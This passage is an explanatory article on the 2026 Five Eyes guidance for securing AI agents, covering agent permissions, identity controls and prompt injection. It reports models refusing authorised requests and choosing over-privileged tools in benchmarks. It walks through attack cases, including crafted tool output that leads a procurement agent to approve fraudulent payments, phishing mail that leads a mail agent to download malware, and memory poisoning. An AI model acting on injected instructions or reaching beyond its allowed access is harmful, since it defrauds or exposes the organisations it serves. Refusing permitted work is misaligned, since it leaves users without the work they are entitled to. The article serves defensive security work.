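# The Five Eyes guidance on securing agentic AI (May 2026)

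## What the guidance is and how an AI agent works

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is official guidance on the security of AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions through tools to pursue a goal. An LLM is an AI model, trained on text, that interprets input and produces text, including instructions to other software. Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance and published it at the turn of April and May 2026. In about thirty pages, they describe what can go wrong when an organisation lets agents act inside its systems, and they recommend controls. They use the term "agentic AI system" for one or more agents together with the tools, data sources, memory and planning steps around them.

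### Authors, dates and legal force

Six agencies wrote the guidance. Two are American, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The others are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom (NCSC-UK). All except CISA are signals intelligence services or parts of one. The five countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. The guidance doesn't name the alliance, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) did in a 24 July notice urging organisations to read the guidance. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic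 AI.

The agencies give two publication dates for the same document. NSA (2026) announced the release on 30 April, but CISA (2026) sent out its bulletin at 9 a.m. US Eastern time on 1 May, and the Australian and New Zealand pages are also dated 1 May. Time zones may explain the Australian and New Zealand dates, since it was already 1 May in Canberra by mid-morning on 30 April at NSA's headquarters in Maryland, but they do not explain CISA's. Canada later issued its own web edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), with small changes of wording, so quotations from the two versions may differ. For example, the original definition of an agentic system refers to "an AI model, such as an LLM", while the Canadian one mentions only the LLM.

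Australia led the work. The NSA wrote that it "joins" the Australian centre and described the remaining agencies as "co-sealing" the document. The Canadian centre likewise described Canada as joining the Australians in its own announcement, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. The Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright. No passage is attributed to a single agency, so every recommendation is the joint view of all six.

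The guidance is advisory, not binding. NSA classes the document as a Cybersecurity Information Sheet and encourages organisations, including those in the defence sector, to review it and adopt its mitigations. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also used the verb "encourage" in a press release reprinted in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*. The document contains no deadline, penalty or certification scheme. In a disclaimer on the last page, the agencies describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. Elsewhere they use much firmer language. They write that organisations should "never" give agents broad or unrestricted access, and in the conclusion they rank human oversight and rigorous monitoring among the "essential prerequisites". These phrases show how strongly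 the agencies hold a professional judgement, but they create no legal duty, although an organisation that ignores them may still breach a law, such as one on privacy.

The guidance is intended for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, in particular organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) labelled its announcement for government and "large organisations & infrastructure", which leaves out small businesses. The guidance deals mainly with systems that run on LLMs. It covers attacks on those systems, weaknesses within them, and harm from the agents' own behaviour when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed criminals' use of AI to attack other people's networks in a separate publication on 27 May.

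### From language model to agent

An LLM by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To do these things, it needs a program that passes its output to other software and brings back the results. Engineers call this program a harness, and official papers such as United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) now use the word too. The word does not appear in the guidance, but the parts the agencies list are largely the ones a harness connects.

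The guidance lists five components: the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any program or interface the agent can call, such as a search engine, a payment system or a command line. External data is whatever the agent looks up while it works, from web pages to company records. Memory keeps information from earlier steps or jobs, and a planning workflow breaks a goal into steps. The people who design the system also set its goals and its triggers, the conditions that start it working. They grant it privileges, which are permissions to use particular tools, systems and data, and they choose metrics to judge its performance.

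A small example shows how these parts work together. The agencies' sample goal is "minimise downtime for this server". Suppose a company gives an agent that goal (the rest of the example is invented). One night a monitoring program reports that the server's disk is 95 per cent full, and this report is the trigger. The harness assembles text for the model containing the operator's standing instructions, the goal, the report, a list of available tools with descriptions, and notes from earlier incidents. The model responds with a short plan, followed by a request in a fixed format to run the disk-usage tool on the server.

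The harness, which is ordinary software, recognises the request, runs the tool under the agent's account and adds the result to the block of text. The model then processes the whole block again. The result shows that old log files take up most of the disk, so the model next requests the company's rules on keeping logs. The rules allow files older than ninety days to be archived. A third request moves those files to the archive, and a fourth checks that the server still responds. The server responds, so the agent stores a note about the incident and stops.

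Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. A conventional maintenance script would have moved old logs every Sunday, or whenever the disk filled up, because a programmer had foreseen the problem. The agent's goal didn't include any instructions about disks or logs, and the model generated the steps turn by turn. The agencies are referring to this when they write that agents differ from earlier LLM systems by "accomplishing underspecified objectives", acting autonomously and making long-term plans. Because the model generates the steps during each run, the same agent with the same goal may take different steps the next night. On a larger job, it might create further agents, which the agencies call sub-agents, and give each one part of the work.

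In this example, the model acts only through tools, which run under an account whose permissions limit the damage a bad decision can do. If the account can only measure disk usage and move old logs, the worst outcome is that logs are moved to the wrong place. If the company has given the agent an administrator's account to save time, the same mistaken output could wipe the server.

If a chatbot took the agent's place, the alert would go to an administrator, who would paste it into a chat window and get back much the same diagnosis, perhaps from the same model, along with a command to type. She might notice that the command would delete the logs instead of moving them, and nothing would happen to the server until she ran it. The agencies describe generative AI as producing text, images, audio or video "intended for human use or action", and agentic AI as building on it by connecting the model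 to software that acts. An agent's mistake, unlike a chatbot's bad suggestion, may already have taken effect by the time anyone sees it, unless the designer has built in a pause for approval.

The guidance is slightly inconsistent about human intervention. In its main definition, agents operate "without continuous human intervention", but in its comparison with generative AI they act "without requiring human intervention". The first wording is better because an agent that stops to ask a person before it archives anything is still an agent, and the agencies recommend such stops for high-impact actions.

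What an agent can do therefore depends only partly on its model. In a July update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited results on cybersecurity tests such as CyberGym and concluded that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model inside it. It wrote that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the results of the most advanced ones. The update is about finding and fixing software flaws, so the comparison may not apply to every kind of work. Still, it supports the agencies' decision to examine the whole system and not the model alone.

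### Three older security ideas

Much of the advice rests on principles that security engineers used long before LLMs. One is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Under this principle, the server agent could read disk usage and move old logs on one machine, using a credential that expires when the job ends. The agencies ask for access to be limited to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed".

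Zero trust is a security model in which the system applies the same checks to every request, even one from inside the company's network or from a sender it has already checked. For details, the agencies refer readers to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Zero Trust Architecture.

Defence in depth means using several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. Suppose the model outputs a request to delete the logs. The agent's account should not have permission to delete them. If someone has granted that permission by mistake, a filter on dangerous commands should block the request. If the filter misses it, the company should be able to restore the logs from a backup. The approach helps only to the extent that the layers fail independently, since a second filter that misses the same commands as the first adds no protection.

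### How the document is laid out

After the definitions, the agencies make some general points, including that agents inherit the weaknesses of LLMs and that each added component gives attackers another way in. They then sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from agents with too much access, or from attackers who steal or imitate an agent's identity. Design and configuration risks come from poor choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only once, when the system starts. Behaviour risks come from agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways, that deceive, or that an attacker manipulates. Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside components. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to find out what an agent did and who should answer for it. A short fictional scenario illustrates each group.

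The groups overlap. In the scenario for behaviour risks, an agent deletes firewall logs at the request of someone without the authority to request this. The deletion depends just as much on the agent's excessive permissions, which belong to the first group.

The recommendations are ordered differently, by the stages of a system's life from design to operation. A box at the start of each stage lists the readers it mainly concerns.

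| Stage | Main readers | Topics | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | Developers | Context given to the model, human oversight, identity, defence in depth | 14 |
| Developing | Developers and vendors | Testing, evaluation, input checks, red teaming (staged attacks), resilience, record-keeping, third-party components | 34 |
| Deploying | Vendors and operators | Threat modelling, governance, gradual roll-out, safe defaults, guardrails, isolation | 23 |
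| Operating | Vendors and operators | Monitoring, checks on outputs, human approval, performance, privileges | 37 |

The boxes also address the other readers. For example, operators who buy an agent from someone else can use the first two stages as a guide to what to look for in it.

The guidance contains 108 bulleted recommendations, which the agencies neither rank nor match to the five groups of risk. A security team that wants all the advice on permissions has to collect it from several stages, from design to operation, and from the appendix. This arrangement is practical for a large organisation with specialists in each role, since each specialist can turn to the relevant stage. A smaller organisation gets little help deciding what to do first, beyond the general advice to start with low-risk tasks.

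In a chapter on future risks, the agencies ask security practitioners and researchers to share threat intelligence, to develop better tests for agents, and to analyse each system as a whole, because many failures arise from interactions between parts that work correctly on their own. Appendix A lists 18 prerequisites for an organisation to consider before adopting any agent. Most are conventional security measures, such as strong authentication, encryption, temporary credentials and a rehearsed incident response plan.

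### What coverage added

Some claims attributed to the guidance do not appear in it. The subheading of CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* attributes to the agencies a warning that most organisations give agents much more access than they can safely monitor or control. The agencies write that organisations "often grant permissions too broadly" during design, but they do not claim that most organisations do this, and they cite no figure or survey. The subheading's other claim, that agents are already at work in critical infrastructure, matches the opening of the guidance.

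The agencies don't give a total number of risks, though some secondary summaries say the guidance lists 23. The chapter on risks has 15 subheadings under four of the groups and none under design and configuration, so any higher count depends on how finely the reader divides the paragraphs.

NCSC-UK, one of the agencies that wrote the guidance, published a blog post on 15 May that New Business reposted. The post summarises the joint text and adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. This test is stricter and clearer than anything in the joint document, but it carries only the British agency's authority. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, NCSC-UK published interim recommendations on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned or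 unintended actions, and was still developing the formal guidance that would replace them.

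## Permissions and identity

In the server example, the agent's account limited the damage that a mistaken output could do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state the general rule that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Nobody can guarantee what a model will output. It may misread a goal or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page (prompt injection). The organisation has limited influence over how often the model goes wrong, but it controls the privileges of the agent's account.

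The likelihood of damage also depends on the model and on what it reads, so "determine" is a little too strong. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository (a shared store of code) led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The leak required access to private code, a way to publish it and exposure to a stranger's text. A reviewer who approved the permissions one at a time could easily have missed the danger.

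The agencies use "privilege compromise" to describe an agent gaining more access than its function needs, even if no attacker is involved. It can result from misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements or roles that an agent inherits by accident. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see all meeting data, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They call this excess access "scope creep" and warn that it can spread. If Agent A fully trusts Agent B, an attacker who compromises B can also affect A.

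Excess access is common and predates AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8 per cent of which had more privileges than they needed. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590, nearly one in ten. That count covers third-party skills, not the agents that companies have deployed.

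### The procurement scenario

In the agencies' main example, a fictional organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Few of the agent's tasks would need all of this access. Chasing a late delivery, for example, requires email and perhaps one contract, but not the power to approve payments.

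Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and actions without checking them. The agencies don't give details, but a payments agent might release money for any invoice that the procurement agent has marked as approved, even one it should have rejected.

An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, for example one that looks up exchange rates. The organisation rated the tool low-risk because its own permissions are harmless. But its results enter the text that the model processes, and the model's next output can trigger a payment. The attacker sends crafted requests that lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

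The agencies call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, and the problem doesn't depend on AI. The deputy's credentials are genuine, so the payment system is right to accept them, but the deputy cannot identify whose request it is serving. The system logs each action under the procurement agent's name. The entries are accurate, since that agent did approve the payments, but to an auditor they look like a trusted agent doing its normal job.

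In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models avoid this mistake. They first read the code of four related open-source programs, including OpenClaw, that connect agents to chat channels and tools. The programs checked whether a message could reach the agent, but none gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of what that user may do. The model therefore had to make almost every decision about authority from little more than the wording of the request.

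The team then wrote pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In a confused-deputy pair, two verified users make the same request, but only one has permission. A model passes if it carries out the permitted request and refuses the other. When the prompt contained no information about permissions, the two inputs were identical, and ten models passed an average of 4.9 per cent of these pairs through random variation alone. Listing the user's permissions in the prompt raised the average to 51.8 per cent.

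Even with full information, the models erred in both directions. Across all 135 pairs, which also cover instructions inside documents, they refused 86 per cent of unauthorised requests and failed to carry out 37 per cent of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 refused only 32 per cent of the unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly all of them but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of the authorised ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that if software outside the model blocked every unauthorised call, the pass rate would reach only 63 per cent, because the software cannot carry out authorised actions that the model has declined.

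The team ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, checking for a confused deputy outside the model takes only a simple lookup in a list of permissions. If the list is right, no unauthorised request gets through, so there is little reason to let the model decide.

### The customer-support scenario

The agencies' other scenario about access concerns a permission that the system checks only once. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information through backend tools. It adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing privileges and grants broad access at start-up. The system stores the result of that first check and reuses it. After an attacker compromises the scheduler, the agent keeps relying on the stored result and can call sensitive account-management functions that should have required a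 new check each time. The agent is poorly isolated from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to them, gains access to data and manipulates payments.

The agencies call the stored result a stale "allow". Suppose an agent starts at 8 a.m. and the system allows it to change customers' account details. At 11 a.m. the security team notices something odd and withdraws that permission. When the agent requests a change at 11.05, the system checks the stored 8 a.m. result and lets the change through. The withdrawal has no effect until someone restarts the agent.

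Checking permissions at every call would have applied the new rule. But if the team had not noticed the problem, the old rule would still have allowed the call. In the agencies' scenario, the access was too broad from the start, so checking every call helps only if someone has also written narrower rules.

A permission can remain in force after the reason for granting it has ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that need a file for one step of a job and keep access to it afterward. The paper's program, Portico, grants access for that step and revokes it when the step ends. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who, tired of permission prompts, allows an agent to email a brochure. The permission covers the whole email tool and doesn't expire, so the agent can later use it to send out sensitive files from the user's home directory. An expiry time would have shortened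 the period of risk. The paper instead ties the permission to a particular folder and recipient, which would have blocked the later email however soon it came.

### Stolen, shared and static keys

In both scenarios the attacker works through the genuine agent, but identity spoofing doesn't require it. Agents prove their identity to services, and to one another, with secret keys or tokens, which are strings of characters. The service can check only the secret, so an attacker who has a copy can pass for the agent and call the service directly. This bypasses any rule built into the agent, such as an instruction to ask before deleting records.

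The agencies blame static, shared or poorly protected keys. A stolen static key works until someone replaces it. If several agents share a key, a thief can reach everything it opens by breaking into the weakest agent, and investigators can't tell from the key which agent acted. Monitoring may also be slow to catch the intruder because, as the agencies point out, detection models usually flag departures from normal behaviour, and this activity comes from a familiar identity.

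According to *AI Identity* (2026), authenticating people ultimately relies on each person having a single body that persists between sessions and is hard to clone. Agents have no equivalent. A service that relies on a key alone treats whatever holds the key as the agent.

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Suppose one company replaces its agents' keys every 90 days and another issues credentials that last 15 minutes. If thefts happen at random moments, a stolen credential will keep working for an average of 45 days at the first company and seven and a half minutes at the second.

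These figures make the short credential look safer than it is. A script can approve many payments in 15 minutes, and a thief who stays on the agent's machine can copy each new credential as it arrives. The second company also has to issue 8,640 credentials every 90 days for each agent that runs continuously. The service that issues them becomes a target, and the agents stop working if it fails.

Many organisations fall far short of the guidance. Much of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55 per cent required no authentication, 29 per cent relied on static tokens or keys, and 30.45 per cent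 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password. Most of the sampled servers without authentication were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

The audit in *Exposed by Design* (2026) had worse results. Of 414 servers, 380 lacked OAuth, and the static tokens in the reported cases were often predictable or empty. Across a wider pool of 640 servers, 687 tools offered to run operating-system commands for anyone who could connect.

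OAuth didn't guarantee good security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the servers that used it and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Of these servers, 96.6 per cent had a flaw in dynamic client registration, the process by which a new program signs itself up automatically. The 119 may not be typical, since the team could not test servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably better guarded. Both studies examined the servers that agents connect to, so they don't show how many agents have their own identity.

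### Which steps the controls would stop

The agencies want developers to build every agent as a "distinct principal", an identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. In a typical scheme, a service sends the agent a challenge, the agent answers it using a private key, and the service verifies the answer with the matching public key. The private key never crosses the network. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "workload identity" for a verifiable identity that belongs to the software itself. It lets an agent authenticate without static secrets such as API keys, which programs use as passwords.

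The agencies also recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and from agents to services. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides do. The guidance says this is "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender can't later deny having sent a message. Mutual TLS can't ensure this, because it authenticates the connection but leaves no signed copy of each message for a third party to check. Cryptographic signatures on commands, which the agencies recommend elsewhere, can provide such a record.

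A trusted registry lists the approved agents and their roles. Operators periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and the system refuses any agent or key that isn't listed. Short-lived credentials expire when the job is complete. Just-in-time credentials, which the agencies reserve for high-impact or privileged actions, are created only when the agent needs them. A policy decision point is a central service that allows or refuses each request under the current rules.

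Attestation is proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. Typically, a trusted component computes a digital fingerprint of the code and signs it, and the service compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The agencies would also forbid agents to change their own privileges, and would require any delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

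Applied to the two scenarios, the controls would work roughly as follows.

| Control | Procurement scenario | Customer-support scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | Does not stop the payments, which the real agent makes, but allows narrower access for each agent | Lets the billing agent distinguish the scheduler from the support agent and refuse it |
| Mutual TLS | Stops an outsider who poses as the procurement agent, but not the real agent | Stops the scheduler from connecting directly to billing and refunds if it has no accepted certificate |
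| Reconciled registry | Stops unlisted agents and keys; after discovery, removing the entry cuts the agent off | Stops an attacker who adds a new agent, but not one who uses a listed agent |
| Short-lived and just-in-time credentials | Leave the agent without payment rights between approved jobs | End the broad start-up grant when the job is over |
| Policy decision point | Stops the payment if the rules cover its origin, supplier and amount | Stops the stale "allow" if the current rules forbid the call |
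| Signed commands | Stop the crafted requests if the payment system requires an authorised employee's signature | Stop account changes under the same condition |
| Attestation | Misses the attack, because the agent's own code is intact | Stops the altered scheduler if the check covers outside components |
| Ban on changing own privileges | Does not stop the payments, because the agent already has the rights | Stops the attacker from using the agent to widen its own access |

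The procurement fraud gets past most of these controls because the agent making the payments is genuine, registered and unmodified. Splitting the work between agents would be a better defence, and the agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". If the agent that reads the tool's results cannot approve payments, the attacker gains much less by misleading it. The other agents would also have to check its outputs before relying on them.

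A policy decision point would help too, but only with detailed rules. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), organisations have to define least privilege at several levels, from the tools an agent can see to the details of each call and the amount of data returned. A rule that covers only tools would let the procurement agent approve any payment. A rule that also covers the details of each call could limit it to known suppliers and amounts that match a purchase order. Siu and colleagues identify a harder case, in which an instruction comes from a document or a tool instead of the user. The check then has to trace which content caused the call, and a list of permissions can't do that.

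Detailed rules can also get lost before they reach the service that enforces them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would deliver any message from the agent to any recipient.

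Attestation is also difficult when an agent changes for legitimate reasons. A code update alters the agent's fingerprint, while a new memory may change its behaviour without altering the fingerprint. According to *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), organisations need a rule for which changes leave an old permission valid, and a fixed limit on authority that nothing in the session can raise. The paper also warns against treating past good behaviour as the only security boundary, since that gives the agent partial control over its own privileges. The agencies recommend trust scores too, but they mention only reducing trust after anomalous behaviour, and a score that can only remove access avoids this problem.

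### Limits of the approach

An agent with a sound identity and a fresh permission can still use its access badly. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), fixed checks on each tool call give a real but limited guarantee, because the rules may permit a call even when the evidence behind the task is out of date. For example, the procurement agent might pay a known supplier the right amount for an order that a manager cancelled an hour earlier.

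Many models also use tools with more privileges than a task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks while an adequate low-privilege one was still available. The rate was below 10 per cent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and 64.9 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B. Temporary faults such as connection errors made models use high-privilege tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 tasks, but used one in 35 tasks after trying two low-privilege tools.

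Telling the models to prefer low privileges helped, though less once tools began to fail. Training one Qwen model to refuse harmful requests cut its score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its use of tools with excessive privileges rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at privileges worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's use of such tools to 27 per cent. These results support the agencies' approach of restricting the account, since a model can't use an administrator's tool that the organisation never made available.

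Someone still has to work out which tools a job needs, which is hard for open-ended work. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant on GitHub. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A classic access token with the broad "repo" scope gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. A token that can only read that one repository would be safer. But the next job, fixing a failed build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small permanent allowance, with temporary extensions that cost the agent more as its access grows. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to such costs.

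Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that uses a task's description to predict which permissions an agent needs. The tasks came from a fictional company with 15 permissions, which Noyan weighted by risk. Restricting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure from granting all 15. Adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4 per cent, but that figure includes permissions the software wrongly withheld.

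At its standard setting, the software withheld necessary access in 21 per cent of the test tasks and granted unnecessary access in 23 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld necessary access less often (11 per cent) but granted unnecessary access more often (42 per cent). Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must wrongly withhold access in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and reach a set level of precision, and neither model met that standard. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a test called AuthBench, which showed that leading models can also make both kinds of error.

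Sometimes a task has no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, a programming interface to Microsoft's services, two or more sets of permissions were each sufficient and none was a smaller version of another. The figure for Google was 3.2 per cent. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so agents in actual use may meet the problem more or less often.

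One of Xu's examples is a program that reads project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. It can hold either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, in 10 services, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations in 27 services. The agencies advise granting the minimum, but that doesn't determine which permission is better. A company that fears tampering would choose the read-only permission, while one that fears leaks might prefer the one that covers fewer operations.

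Checks also take time. Noyan quotes response times of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds for Claude Haiku and estimates that the smaller software would take from tens to several hundred milliseconds. One such delay hardly matters before a long task, but consulting Haiku before each of 200 tool calls would add between 2 minutes and 3 minutes 20 seconds. A policy decision point that applies fixed rules should be much faster, but the agencies don't estimate the delay or the expense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls on researchers to measure delays, wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, since the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems.

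These controls are difficult to implement. GitHub's tokens for apps last an hour, and Parkinson and colleagues note that shorter lifetimes would require a way to revoke tokens online or an intermediary between the agent and GitHub. If a central decision service fails, an organisation must either halt critical work or let requests through and accept the risk, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by Permit.io, which sells authorisation software. The agencies' general preference for fail-safe settings suggests they would favour halting.

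Per-request checks also need a record of earlier requests. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the single purchase for one agent before either goes ahead. Retrying a request that timed out can also buy the item twice, because the first attempt may have succeeded. Revoking the permission at that point blocks the retry but doesn't cancel a purchase the seller has already processed.

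## Prompt injection and other untrusted input

In the procurement scenario, text from a compromised tool was enough to change what the model did next, so the attacker didn't need the agent's key. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email with instructions that lead a company's mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Unlike ordinary phishing, this attack doesn't need an employee to click on anything, because the agent reads incoming mail as part of its job.

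### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software has a similar-looking flaw called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website builds each query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it, perhaps exposing every customer's record. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database can store or compare the text but never runs it.

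LLMs have no equivalent. The harness joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any outside material into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A developer can add labels to show where an email begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too, so they reduce the chance that the model will follow instructions in the email but don't eliminate it.

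NCSC-UK published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer can fix an ordinary confused deputy by checking whose authority lies behind each request. No known fix removes all of the risk from an LLM, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection.

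The argument is about whether a defence can guarantee that attacks fail. Better training can make successful attacks rare, and recent models do resist them much better, but a low success rate is not a guarantee in the way that a rule the database cannot break is. The joint guidance, which NCSC-UK co-wrote less than five months later, doesn't repeat the warning that the flaw may be permanent. It says strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

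### Why agents are more exposed than chatbots

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, as with the phishing email, the user is innocent and an attacker plants the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a hotel review or a web page.

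An agent gathers text by itself, whereas a chatbot without tools reads only what its user pastes in. The agencies point out that a web search can add material to the prompt. Nobody at the company has chosen or read that material. Because the agent can also act on it, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

An agent's memory can make an attack last longer. If the email agent saves a summary of the malicious message, the planted instruction may return weeks later during an unrelated job, even if someone has deleted the original email.

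The ability to work from vague requests makes agents useful, but it also makes them easier to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted test tasks by how much the user left to outside text. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new postal address. Others named the action but left the details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". The vaguest told the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, where an attacker's instruction looks like one more item. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases with the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two groups that named the action.

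### What the recommended controls can do

The agencies recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. Typically the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything a tool returns. If an email tells the agent to download a file but the developer has forbidden downloads, a model trained on this hierarchy will usually ignore the email. The hierarchy helps less when the email doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions. For example, if the developer has told the agent to handle customers' requests, the agent may treat a request in an attacker's email as one of them.

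The agencies suggest retrieving relevant documents into the prompt to reduce invented answers. This can help, but it also lets anyone who can edit those documents add text to the prompt.

The guidance also says that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources". *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a job application to show that a single level of trust per source is too crude. A candidate may describe their own qualifications, but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them or state that the personnel department has already approved it. Similarly, a supplier may set the amount on its own bill but may not change what the company pays someone else. The agent therefore has to judge each statement by what its author has the right to decide.

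David C passes on a simpler rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger. The harness can enforce this by switching off tools, so the model doesn't have to judge whom to trust. But an agent under this rule couldn't look up an order in the company's private records while answering a customer's email.

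Input validation works well on fields with a strict format. A program can check that a date field contains only a date and that an invoice number has eight digits, which leaves no room for an instruction. It can't do this for the body of an email, where almost any sentence is legitimate. Sanitisation can remove hidden text and unwanted attachments, but it won't remove a visible instruction in plain English.

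Injection filters are meant to recognise malicious instructions by their wording or meaning. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The agencies also recommend "semantic analysis", which is harder to evade, but the software still has to distinguish a malicious request from a normal one. That software may itself be an LLM, with the same weakness as the model it protects.

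Finally, the agencies ask operators to validate tool responses "to prevent malicious or unsafe instructions". Validation can realistically do this for a tool that should return only a temperature, because the harness can reject anything except a number. But a search tool returns ordinary prose, so the operator must again rely on a filter, and "partially mitigate" is more accurate than "prevent".

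### Tests with attackers who adapt

For years, developers tested defences mainly against fixed attacks. A common test, AgentDojo, contains 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). Because the planted text stays the same, a filter can score well by recognising its style.

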